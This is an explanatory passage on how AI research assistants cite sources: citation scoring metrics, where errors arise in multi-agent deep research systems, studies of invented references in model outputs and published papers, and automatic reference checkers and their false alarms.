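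*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) does without an outside judge altogether. The idea is that a good citation is both necessary and sufficient. If the program removes the cited text, the model should become less likely to write the sentence. If the program keeps only the cited text, the model should be about as likely to write it as before. Adding the two effects gives

reward = log [P(sentence | cited text only) / P(sentence | everything except the cited text)].

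Suppose the model would write a sentence with probability 0.16 when it sees only the cited passage and 0.02 when it sees everything except that passage. The reward is log(0.16/0.02), or about 2.1. For an irrelevant passage, the probabilities might be 0.03 and 0.19, which gives about −1.8. Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters. Chuang and colleagues used this reward both to choose among possible citations and to train the model, and citation scores rose by up to 5.3 points out of 100.

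This is a clever way to avoid paying raters, but it measures whether the passage led the model to write the sentence, which isn't quite the same as whether the passage supports it. The reward can be high even when the model misreads the passage, because the passage may still have led to the sentence. If the model already knows a fact from training, removing the passage may change very little, so a good citation can earn a low reward.

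OpenScholar ran its system's full process of drafting, criticism and correction, kept the good results, and trained a smaller model on them. This let the smaller model learn from corrections that no person had written.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually score citations with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that the cited sources actually support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they are attached to. Suppose an assistant gives the tenant these five claims:

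| Claim | Sources cited | Do they support it? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord has 30 days to return a deposit | Tenancy act | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The landlord can charge for cleaning only if the flat is dirtier than before | Tenancy act, housing guide | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| The landlord has to provide receipts | Housing guide, newspaper article on rents | Yes, the guide does | 1 of 2 |
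| Tenants win most disputes | Tribunal page on how to file a dispute | No | 0 of 1 |
| Filing a dispute is free | None | No | None to count |

The sources support three of the five claims, and four of the six citations help:

- citation recall = 3/5 = 0.60
- citation precision = 4/6 = 0.67
- harmonic mean = 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67) = 0.63

Neither the act nor the guide is enough to support the second claim alone, so graders need a careful definition of "help". Gao and colleagues reject a citation only if it can't support the claim by itself and removing it doesn't change whether the other citations support the claim. The act counts because the claim about cleaning loses its support without it, whereas the claim about receipts is still supported without the newspaper article.

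Researchers report both recall and precision because either is easy to inflate alone. Suppose the tribunal's page also lists filing as free. If the assistant attached all four sources to all five claims, recall would rise to 4/5 = 0.80. But only 5 of the 20 citations would help support the claims they were attached to, so precision would fall to 0.25. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.53, while the harmonic mean would be 0.38, which better reflects how frustrating the answer would be to read.

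An assistant can also improve its scores by saying less, and neither recall nor precision measures the useful information it leaves out. If it deleted the last two claims, recall would be 1.00 and precision 0.80. The tenant is better off without the claim about winning disputes, but might have liked to know that filing is free.

Citation recall is also easy to confuse with search sensitivity, the other kind of recall. A report that found only a quarter of the relevant studies can have perfect citation recall if it describes them correctly. A source can also fully support a claim and still be wrong, as with GopherCite's answer about Red Bull.

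### Where errors enter a long report

Developers can't tell what to fix from a score for the finished report. Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. One component condenses the web pages, research agents write notes from the condensed text, and an assembling agent turns the notes into the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, since facts and citations can change each time one agent passes them to the next.

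Their method, published in August 2026, compares what each agent wrote with what that agent had received. A model judge looks for passages in the agent's input that support a sentence, checks whether those passages had citations, and then checks whether the sentence kept them. This gives four types of error:

- Hallucination: the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but the part that does so had no citation.
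- Uncited output: the input had a citation and the agent dropped it. One report repeated a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without citing the letter, although the research note had done so.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all. One note cited a press release for PwC's billion-dollar investment in AI and added that this was about 0.5 percent of annual income, a figure that came from other documents.

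"Hallucination" here means only that the agent didn't get the statement from its input. In one example, the page the report cited did discuss some of the points in question, but the agent hadn't received those parts of the page and may have drawn on its training instead.

Hirsch and colleagues ran three open systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research tasks. They sampled up to ten sentences per system for each task and dropped those that needed no citation. The table shows how much of the sampled text contained an error.

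| What the agent produced | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Error rates were between 0.9 and 14.9 percent when an agent dealt with one document, and 62 percent when AI-Q's search service summarized several pages at once. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the summaries of several pages came from an outside search company, and the model behind a summary clearly matters. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit did the same job on single pages with very different results. But the research notes also combined several pages, and in each of the three systems at least about half of the sampled sentences had errors. Much of the difficulty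 seems to come from combining documents.

The type of error varied too. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79 percent of the research agent's errors but 31 percent of the assembling agent's. Hirsch and colleagues think this is because the assembling agent ran on a stronger model. TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout, and most of its errors at every stage were hallucinations, which fits that explanation. Nobody has yet tested it by swapping the models.

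They then traced the errors in the finished reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent arose at the assembling agent and 14.8 percent at the research agent. The research agent's share is small even though the table shows that the research notes were far worse than the final report, partly because many of the notes never made it into the report.

Another limitation is that the tracing works backwards and stops at the first faulty agent it reaches. If a research agent makes up a fact and the assembling agent repeats it without its citation, the error is attributed only to the assembling agent. The 84.7 percent figure is therefore a good guide to which agent to fix first, but it makes the earlier agents look more reliable than they are.

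Some errors passed through the whole chain. In one AI-Q run, the search service summarized articles about a new US Space Force office and added a promise to share tracking data. None of the articles contained that promise. The research agent repeated it and attached the articles' URLs, and the assembling agent accurately summarized the research agent's note. The reader got a made-up claim with links to three real articles, although two of the three agents had made no error by the test's standards.

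The other systems failed differently. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited internal notes by code number, and readers could not open those notes. TrajectoryKit often attached a precise but made-up statistic to a real source, and hallucinations accounted for 95 percent of the errors in its reports. Yet its score for overall report quality was competitive with MS-Agent's, so developers who look only at a quality score could easily miss the hallucinations.

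To check the automatic labels, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q themselves, two students to a sentence, with a third to settle disagreements. The automatic method gave exactly the same label as the students 76 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the method and the students and 0.71 between the students themselves. The method therefore agreed with the students nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but nobody checked its labels for the other two systems.

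The judge was also fairly lenient. Its instructions defined "fully supported" to mean that "most information in the statement" came from the documents, so a sentence with one wrong detail could pass.

### Two attempts at a repair

Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to change AI-Q in two ways, and tested each change separately on 50 tasks. First, they gave the assembling agent the original extracts from the cited pages instead of the research notes. This applies the old reference rule of passing on the source, not just your account of it, to exchanges between programs. Second, they added one sentence to the assembling agent's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

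| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five points without making the reports noticeably worse. The standard errors on the recall figures are between three and four points, so the gain could be partly or entirely luck, although Hirsch and colleagues call it substantial. The 6.5-point rise in precision from using extracts is somewhat more convincing, because the standard errors on precision are two to three points.

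The added instruction to use only cited information did change how the assembling agent failed. Sentences with no citation fell from 48 to 13 percent of its errors. But citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 percent, so other citation errors must have made up a larger share than before. The agent may sometimes have attached one of the sources a sentence needed and left out the rest. That would be a small improvement for the tenant, who would at least have one document to open.

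## Invented references

An invented reference is a citation to a work that doesn't exist. Models that answer from memory still produce many invented references when asked for scholarly papers. Systems that can cite only documents they have fetched produce almost none, but giving a system web search doesn't by itself impose that restriction. Invented references have also reached published papers, where they are a small but growing share of references.

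### How a model writes a reference to nothing

References have a fixed form, so a model that strings likely words together can easily invent a convincing one. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a paper at a leading AI conference. The paper cited a 2023 article on watermarks for source code, supposedly by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Every part of the reference is plausible, but Xu and colleagues could find no such article.

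Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and got about 332,000, of which half were invented. Models seem to recall some references and make up the rest. When the researchers repeated a request, real papers came back far more often than invented ones. They measured this as

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of citations).

A model that gives 100 citations with only 42 different titles scores 0.58. DeepSeek averaged 0.58 for real papers and 0.23 for invented ones.

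The share of invented references also rose with the supposed year of publication, from 28 percent for 2000 to 99 percent for 2025. Other papers have had less time to cite recent work, so a model's training text contains few or no copies of the correct reference.

Obscure subjects have the same problem. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three psychiatric disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). It invented 6 percent of the references on major depression, but 28 percent on binge eating disorder and 29 percent on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied much less. A question about children who take melatonin for years is probably more like the last two.

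### The headline about ChatGPT's references

The same study led to a widely quotable headline in November 2025. On the news site Tech.co, Mallett (2025) reported it as "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time". Linardon and colleagues' actual counts were:

- 35 of the 176 references (20 percent) were invented.
- 64 (36 percent) were real but contained at least one error.
- 77 (44 percent) were real and correct.

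GPT-4o therefore invented one reference in five. The headline's 56 percent comes from adding the first two groups together (99 out of 176). Mallett's article gives the correct figure for invented references but says that ChatGPT made errors on 141, which is the number of real references.

The study's own abstract also overstates the share of references that were invented or inaccurate, putting it at "nearly two-thirds." That figure seems to come from adding 19.9 percent of all 176 references to 45.4 percent of the 141 real ones, even though the two percentages have different bases.

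An invented reference cites a paper that doesn't exist, whereas a reference with a wrong page number usually still lets the reader find a real paper. Researchers differ on how to classify references with the wrong title or authors. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched an actual work. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a real title with a substantially wrong list of authors as a hallucinated citation. Rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

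### What retrieval prevents

Tay argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that retrieval should reduce or even eliminate references to works that don't exist. This is true of the numbered-passage design in the previous section, because the model can cite only documents on its list.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models had to cite about ten papers from a list they were given. At most 1.2 percent of any model's citations matched nothing on the list. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was zero.

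A program can also run a search and then let the model write its references freely. The search results make real references more likely, but the model can still add others from memory. When Xu and colleagues switched on search and step-by-step reasoning for their 13 models, the average share of invented references rose from 52.7 to 54.8 percent, and GPT-5's share rose from 42.5 to 59.0 percent. The researchers could use only the settings that an outside service offered, so the models may not have searched properly, or at all. The result is weak evidence about the value of search, but it shows that turning on a search setting doesn't guarantee real references.

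In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found invented web addresses even in systems designed to search. They tested the links from ten of these systems and looked up each dead one in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had ever existed. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented.

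By this measure, between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of the addresses were invented. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, as one would expect from an agent that cites pages in a slightly outdated search index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, so those models may have written some addresses from memory. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a dead link to a real page it never saved would be counted as invented.

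### How OpenScholar works

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built a system that ties its citations to passages it has fetched. *Nature* published the final version of the paper in February 2026. OpenScholar answers a question as follows:

1. It searches a store of 45 million open-access papers, which the team had split into more than 230 million passages of about 250 words. It takes the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question, then adds results from a keyword search and a web search of academic sites.
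2. A reranker scores the passages for relevance. The program also considers how often other papers have cited the source, and allows at most three passages per paper. For questions that need several papers, the top ten passages go to the model.
3. The model drafts an answer with numbered citations and writes up to three comments on the draft, such as that it covers only one kind of experiment.
4. If a comment identifies missing material, the program searches again. The model then revises the answer, taking one comment at a time.
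5. The model adds any missing citations from the passages it has fetched.

The team removed these steps one at a time to see which mattered. They scored citations with the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision, on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the reranker lowered the score of the version built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 47.9 to 28.2. Removing the comments raised that version's score slightly, from 47.9 to 50.2, but lowered the GPT-4o version's score from 39.5 to 31.0. Self-criticism may therefore be worth the extra computing only when the model is good enough to act on it.

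### OpenScholar against GPT-4o and PaperQA2

Asai and colleagues also wrote a test, ScholarQABench, with 2,967 questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. For 100 of the questions, experts listed what a good answer should contain, and for another 108 they wrote full answers. The remaining 2,759 have no model answer, so the team scored only the citations in responses to them.

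When GPT-4o answered from memory, it invented 78 to 90 percent of its references to recent literature, according to the paper's abstract. The detailed results in the 2024 version differ slightly, at 79 percent in computer science and 95 percent in biomedicine. OpenScholar invented none, mostly because it is designed to cite by passage number, while GPT-4o had to recall titles.

The 100 computer science questions are a better test of quality. The comparison included PaperQA2, another research agent that fetches papers and uses GPT-4o to write from them.

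| System | Correctness | Citation score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30 to $2.30 |
| OpenScholar, small model | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |

According to the *Nature* abstract, which Price (2026) reposted in *Journal Article*, the small version leads GPT-4o by 6.1 percent and PaperQA2 by 5.5 percent. These figures match the point differences in the table.

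OpenScholar scored higher than PaperQA2 on content but not on citations. OpenScholar's small version and PaperQA2 had almost the same citation score in computer science, and PaperQA2 was ahead on two of the other three sets of questions that needed several papers. PaperQA2 was also at a disadvantage because the team could give it only papers that were free to download. General qualities such as length and the use of citations made up 40 percent of the correctness score, so that score partly measures presentation.

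### Expert preferences and answer length

Sixteen scientists then compared OpenScholar's answers with the 108 expert-written ones. They preferred the small version's answer 51 percent of the time and the GPT-4o version's 70 percent of the time. The experts were doctoral students and researchers who spent about 56 minutes on each answer, so the result doesn't show that OpenScholar can match a proper literature review.

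OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the experts'. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while the experts averaged 424. Readers might have preferred OpenScholar's answers simply because they were longer.

To test this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. The scientists preferred the short answer or called it a tie in 75 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the full-length answers, so length probably explains little of that version's success. But the team reported wins and ties together, so the short answers may have had fewer outright wins. They didn't repeat the experiment with the small version, whose 51 percent leaves a much smaller margin for a length effect.

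The scientists also preferred plain GPT-4o's answer 32 percent of the time, even though most of its references probably didn't exist. In a sample of 59 written explanations for their choices, only 9 percent mentioned citations. So developers who rely on readers' preferences could easily miss invented references.

### Rates in newer models

The GPT-4o in these tests dates from May 2024 and is several generations old. The share of references it invented also depended heavily on the task. It invented about 80 percent or more when Asai and colleagues tested it, but 20 percent when Linardon and colleagues asked about broader subjects.

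Two sources have tested newer models answering from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares ten models on references for academic writing. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests the newest models, but on sections of Thai law instead of papers. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Type of system | What it had to cite | Share invented | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, mostly from 2025, from memory | Computer science papers | 14% to 95% | Xu and colleagues |
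| Ten models, from memory | Academic works | 11% (GPT-5-mini) to 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* |
| Claude Fable 5.2, from memory | Sections of Thai law | 0.02% | *NitiBench+* |
| Eight models with search | Web addresses | 3.0% to 8.8% | Rao and colleagues |
| Two deep research agents | Web addresses | 3.5% (OpenAI) and 13.3% (Gemini) | Rao and colleagues |
| Models citing from a list | Papers on the list | 0% to 1.2% | *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* |

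The high rates in the first row are partly due to the instructions. Xu and colleagues demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, so a model that could recall only four papers had to invent the other six. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates of invention and also gave far fewer references than the others. A librarian who knows of three good papers should give only those three, and following the same rule would help a chatbot avoid inventing references.

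The Thai law results show that the newest models can cite laws from memory and invent almost none. Claude Fable 5.2 made up one section out of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one out of 3,692. But a country's laws are a small, numbered collection compared with the scientific literature, so these rates may not carry over to papers. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had invention rates at or near zero, while several small open models still had rates of 2 to 24 percent because they rarely or never used the tool.

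The most recent figures for papers are less encouraging. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes a test in which models filled in missing citations in real text. A database lookup matched 70.5 percent of GPT-5.1's suggestions. Of 100 sampled from the rest, 79 were either invented or real works under a wrong title, so between a fifth and a quarter of all its suggestions had one of these faults. In neurocritical care, a narrow medical specialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27 percent of GPT's references and 50 percent of Grok's were invented. None of these tests of scholarly references included Claude Fable 5.2 or a GPT-6 model.

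### An audit of 111 million references

Authors are supposed to check references before they publish, but many evidently don't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that journals may not yet have reviewed.

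The first search covered two large open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent of the titles. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and re-extracted titles that the software had garbled. After another search, 1.54 percent remained unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar.

Some references still had no match, but this doesn't prove that AI invented them, because some references failed the same tests before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the increase. Suppose 30 in 10,000 references had no match in 2022, and 70 in 10,000 have none now. The method attributes 40 of the 70 to AI. If u is the old rate and e is the increase, the chance that AI invented any one unmatched reference is

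e / (e + u) = 40 / (40 + 30) = 57 percent.

The method can thus estimate the total number of invented references without identifying any of them. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The estimates were within the margin of error every time.

By August 2025, invented references made up 0.21 percent of all references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN. Most of the affected papers contained only a few. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

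The researchers call this estimate conservative because they accepted loose title matches and left out references without titles. But their data stop in August, so they extrapolated the rest of the year from an exponential growth curve. They also assumed that AI caused the whole increase. A link between AI-sounding prose and unmatched references supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

Topaz and colleagues found a far lower rate of invented references in a *Lancet* study. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that they checked 97.1 million biomedical references and identified 4,046 as invented, or about 4 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is 270 in 100,000. Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* figure includes earlier years, when invented references were rarer. The *Lancet* study also checked only references with a DOI or PubMed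 number, so it would have missed invented references without one. Both studies show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. When bioRxiv papers later appeared in journals, 85 percent of their invented references were still there.

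### Whom the invented references credit

Many invented references name people who don't seem to exist. The names were 22 percent less likely than those in genuine references to match a real researcher in a related field. The researchers they did match had on average 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common, though the team inferred gender from first names and calls this evidence only suggestive.

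The invented references leaned towards prominent authors, which fits the way models write references, since prominent researchers' names appear more often in training text. The real references in the same papers leaned the same way, so removing the invented ones would leave some of the bias in place.

People who cite invented works tend to be less established. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had unmatched references had 62 percent fewer earlier publications than senior authors on similar papers without them. Newer researchers may use AI more, and they are less likely to notice that a paper in their field doesn't exist.

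### Automatic checks and their false alarms

The audit's method can't show an editor or reader whether a particular reference is real. A DOI lookup is the simplest automatic check, but a working DOI proves little on its own. In Linardon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its 35 invented references, and 21 of these led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a program that tested only whether the DOI worked would have passed them. Rejecting every reference with a faulty DOI would also be a mistake, because 51 of the 135 real references had one.

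Many programs therefore search by title and allow for small differences. They count the edits, meaning the characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. A common measure is

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer title).

CiteVerifier, a program by Xu and colleagues, counts a title as a match only if the similarity is above 0.9, so an 80-character title could have up to seven wrong characters and still match.

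They ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references from AI and computer security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these by hand:

- 1,301 were real academic works.
- 490 were websites and other non-academic sources.
- 136 were real works with serious errors in the reference.
- 603 were untraceable.

About 71 percent of the alarms were therefore false. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the references it checked, but bad references were even rarer in these papers, so the false alarms outnumbered them. The program did much better on references straight from language models, half of which were invented. In a sample of 400 flagged references, 392 were invented. An alarm is therefore strong evidence against a reference from a chatbot answering from memory, but much weaker evidence against one in a published paper. An untraceable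 reference may not come from AI, since one of the examples appeared in a 2022 conference paper that predates ChatGPT's release.

False alarms are especially common when a database is incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports how AI checkers handled legal citations missing from CourtListener, a database of American court records. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them as invented, GPT-5 flagged 25 percent, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 flagged 11 percent. A librarian who can't find a book in one catalogue tries another, and a checking program that can't find a citation should report "not found" instead of "does not exist".

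Databases can also contain works that don't exist, because Google Scholar creates entries from the reference lists of other papers. Zhao and colleagues therefore accepted such an entry only if it had at least three citations. That helps, but Xu and colleagues found one faulty reference with 220 citations on Google Scholar.

Checks are most useful before the reader gets the answer. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept suggesting addresses that the tool had flagged.

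The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of the addresses, often because of paywalls or websites that block programs. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89 percent led to pages that were live or that a person could probably reach. A reader can resolve most of these uncertain cases by clicking the link.

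## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A citation can point to a real paper on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. About one in six citations in medical papers has this problem. Most AI systems tested in 2025 and 2026 seem to make this mistake more often, but published error rates range from under 10 percent to over 60 percent, partly because researchers count errors differently. Most of these studies also use an AI model to check whether sources support the claims, and these models make many mistakes themselves.

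### One study, four unsupported sentences

Suppose the school nurse's assistant finds a study (invented here) of 80 autistic children who took melatonin every night for two years. Six of them had regular headaches. The researchers saw no delay in puberty but warned that their study was too small to rule one out. Their introduction also mentions a survey in which one parent in 20 gave their child melatonin. The assistant could cite this study for any of these sentences:

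| What the assistant writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Six percent of the children had headaches. | Wrong number: six out of 80 is 7.5 percent. |
| In a two-year study of healthy schoolchildren, 7.5 percent had headaches. | Wrong population: the children were all autistic. |
| Melatonin does not delay puberty in autistic children. | Too strong: the researchers could not rule out a delay. |
| One parent in 20 gives their child melatonin. | Second-hand: the figure comes from the survey, which the study only mentions. |

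All four sentences would pass a check that the paper exists and is about children and melatonin. The wrong percentage does little harm, but the sentence about puberty could do a lot, because the nurse would give parents a reassurance that the researchers deliberately withheld. The survey figure may be accurate, but the nurse would have to find the survey to learn which parents took part.

Some citations point to a source unrelated to the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an AI agent that put the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine at about 91 percent. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial, but the PubMed ID it gave belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

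### How often human authors misquote their sources

Medical researchers have been counting these errors since the 1980s. They use "quotation" for any claim an author credits to a source, even a paraphrase. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9 percent were wrong.

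About half of these were major errors (8.0 percent of all quotations), which usually means the source did not support the claim at all. One paper stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors made up another 7.8 percent. For example, one paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Second-hand quotations, like the survey figure above, came to 5.3 percent in the 18 studies that counted them.

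The rate is lower than the 25.4 percent the same two researchers reported ten years earlier in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) because the earlier figure counted errors per reference and the newer one counts them per quotation. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors among 100 references give an error rate of 25 percent per reference but only 16 percent (25/156) per quotation. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already switched to counting per quotation and got a lower rate than earlier reviews. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for their older set of studies using an estimated number of quotations, they got 17.0 percent, so authors have not become more accurate.

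Results vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. One in six is therefore a rough average for medicine, and other fields may differ.

### Fourteen models on the open web

The widest comparison of AI models comes from a team at the accounting firm PwC. In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write cited reports. The questions came from two public test sets, 130 in all. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their links and fetched the pages. It then scored every pairing of a sentence and a page on three points:

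- whether the link opened
- whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence
- whether the page supported the specific facts in the sentence

A model judge decided the last two.

For the 11 frontier models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were on topic. The cited pages supported the claims much less often, from 39 percent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 54 percent, below the small Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69 percent, so a better model doesn't necessarily cite better. The three open models scored between 24 and 51 percent, and each produced a cited report less than half the time.

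Links in these reports nearly always lead to a page about the right subject. This reassures readers, so they can easily miss when the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

Onweller and colleagues then limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is one request to a tool, such as a web search. The table shows the share of sentence-and-page pairs in which the judge found that the page supported the sentence.

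| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The abstract gives the average fall as "approximately 42%", which is the average of two falls in percentage points, 61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to its starting level, GPT-5.4 fell 79 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 fell 28 percent. Most of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150 calls.

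Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. A model with more pages to draw on has more chances to mix them up. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that errors were much more common when deep research agents had to combine several documents.

### How the scoring may have lowered the rates

Several features of this test probably make the citations look worse than they are.

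The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was unsure. This rule is reasonable if the judge can read the whole page. But for the check on topic, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the same limit applied to the check on facts. If it did, the judge would have marked a correct figure from page 12 of a government report as unsupported.

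The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Suppose an assistant tells the nurse that melatonin is a hormone, that most trials last a few weeks, and that one study followed 80 children for two years, with a link to that study after the last sentence. The program would check all three sentences against the study and might find support for only the last one, for a score of one in three. Onweller and colleagues point out that many models use one citation for several sentences, so the rule is sensible for some passages. In this one, it would count two errors that a human reader would not.

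A related problem affects sentences that need two sources. The tenant's assistant wrote a sentence about cleaning charges that needed support from both the tenancy act and the housing guide. Onweller's program checks each source separately, so it could have counted that sentence as two failures.

These last two problems could well get worse as a model searches more, because longer searches tend to produce longer passages and more sentences that combine sources. Some of the fall in the table may therefore come from the scoring. Scoring is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's 62-point fall, but it might explain much of Claude's 22-point fall.

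The numbers of reports and citations may also be small. Success rates such as 83.3, 93.3 and 96.7 percent match 25, 28 and 29 reports out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives any of them, so each model probably answered about 30 questions. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each row of the tool-call experiment, but 11 out of 14 would give 78.6 percent. GPT-5.4's scores also differ more between the team's two experiments than they should. It scored 47.7 percent in the main comparison, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but at least ten points lower with a limit of 70, 100 or 150 calls.

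The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and then adjusted the judge, but didn't report how often the reviewers agreed with it. Even with 100 decisions, an estimate of the judge's accuracy could easily be off by seven or eight points.

The rates of 39 to 77 percent are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for estimating how often a careful reader would find a citation wrong. The gap between how often cited pages are on topic and how often they support the stated facts is more certain, because it appears in all 14 models and is wide in most of them.

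### Reading more of each source

Searching more is different from reading more of what the search finds. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, July 2026) tested the effect of reading on an agent whose model, with four billion weights, was small enough to run on a laptop. In each of 63 tasks, the agent read the title and abstract of a recent AI paper and wrote a short cited account of earlier research on the subject. Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model could see while writing.

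With 400 characters per source, or roughly 60 words, the sources supported 45 percent of the cited claims. With 1,500 characters, they supported 58 percent, and most of the gain came between 400 and 800. The extra reading made the answer about 235 tokens longer, a small increase for a gain of 13 percentage points.

Chaganti also ran the agent without its search, giving it the papers that the original authors had cited. Support for its claims rose from 37 to 58 percent as the model saw more of each paper. With 1,500 characters of each paper, the model supported its claims equally well whether it had those papers or the ones its own search had found.

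Reading more did nothing to help the agent find the right papers. It cited about 40 percent of the papers on the original authors' reference lists, however much of each source it saw. Chaganti calls this share citation recall, but it is closer to search sensitivity than to the citation recall discussed earlier. The search found 43 percent of the expected papers and the model cited about 92 percent of those:

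0.43 × 0.92 = 0.40.

A better writer could hardly have improved on that, because the search had already missed most of the papers.

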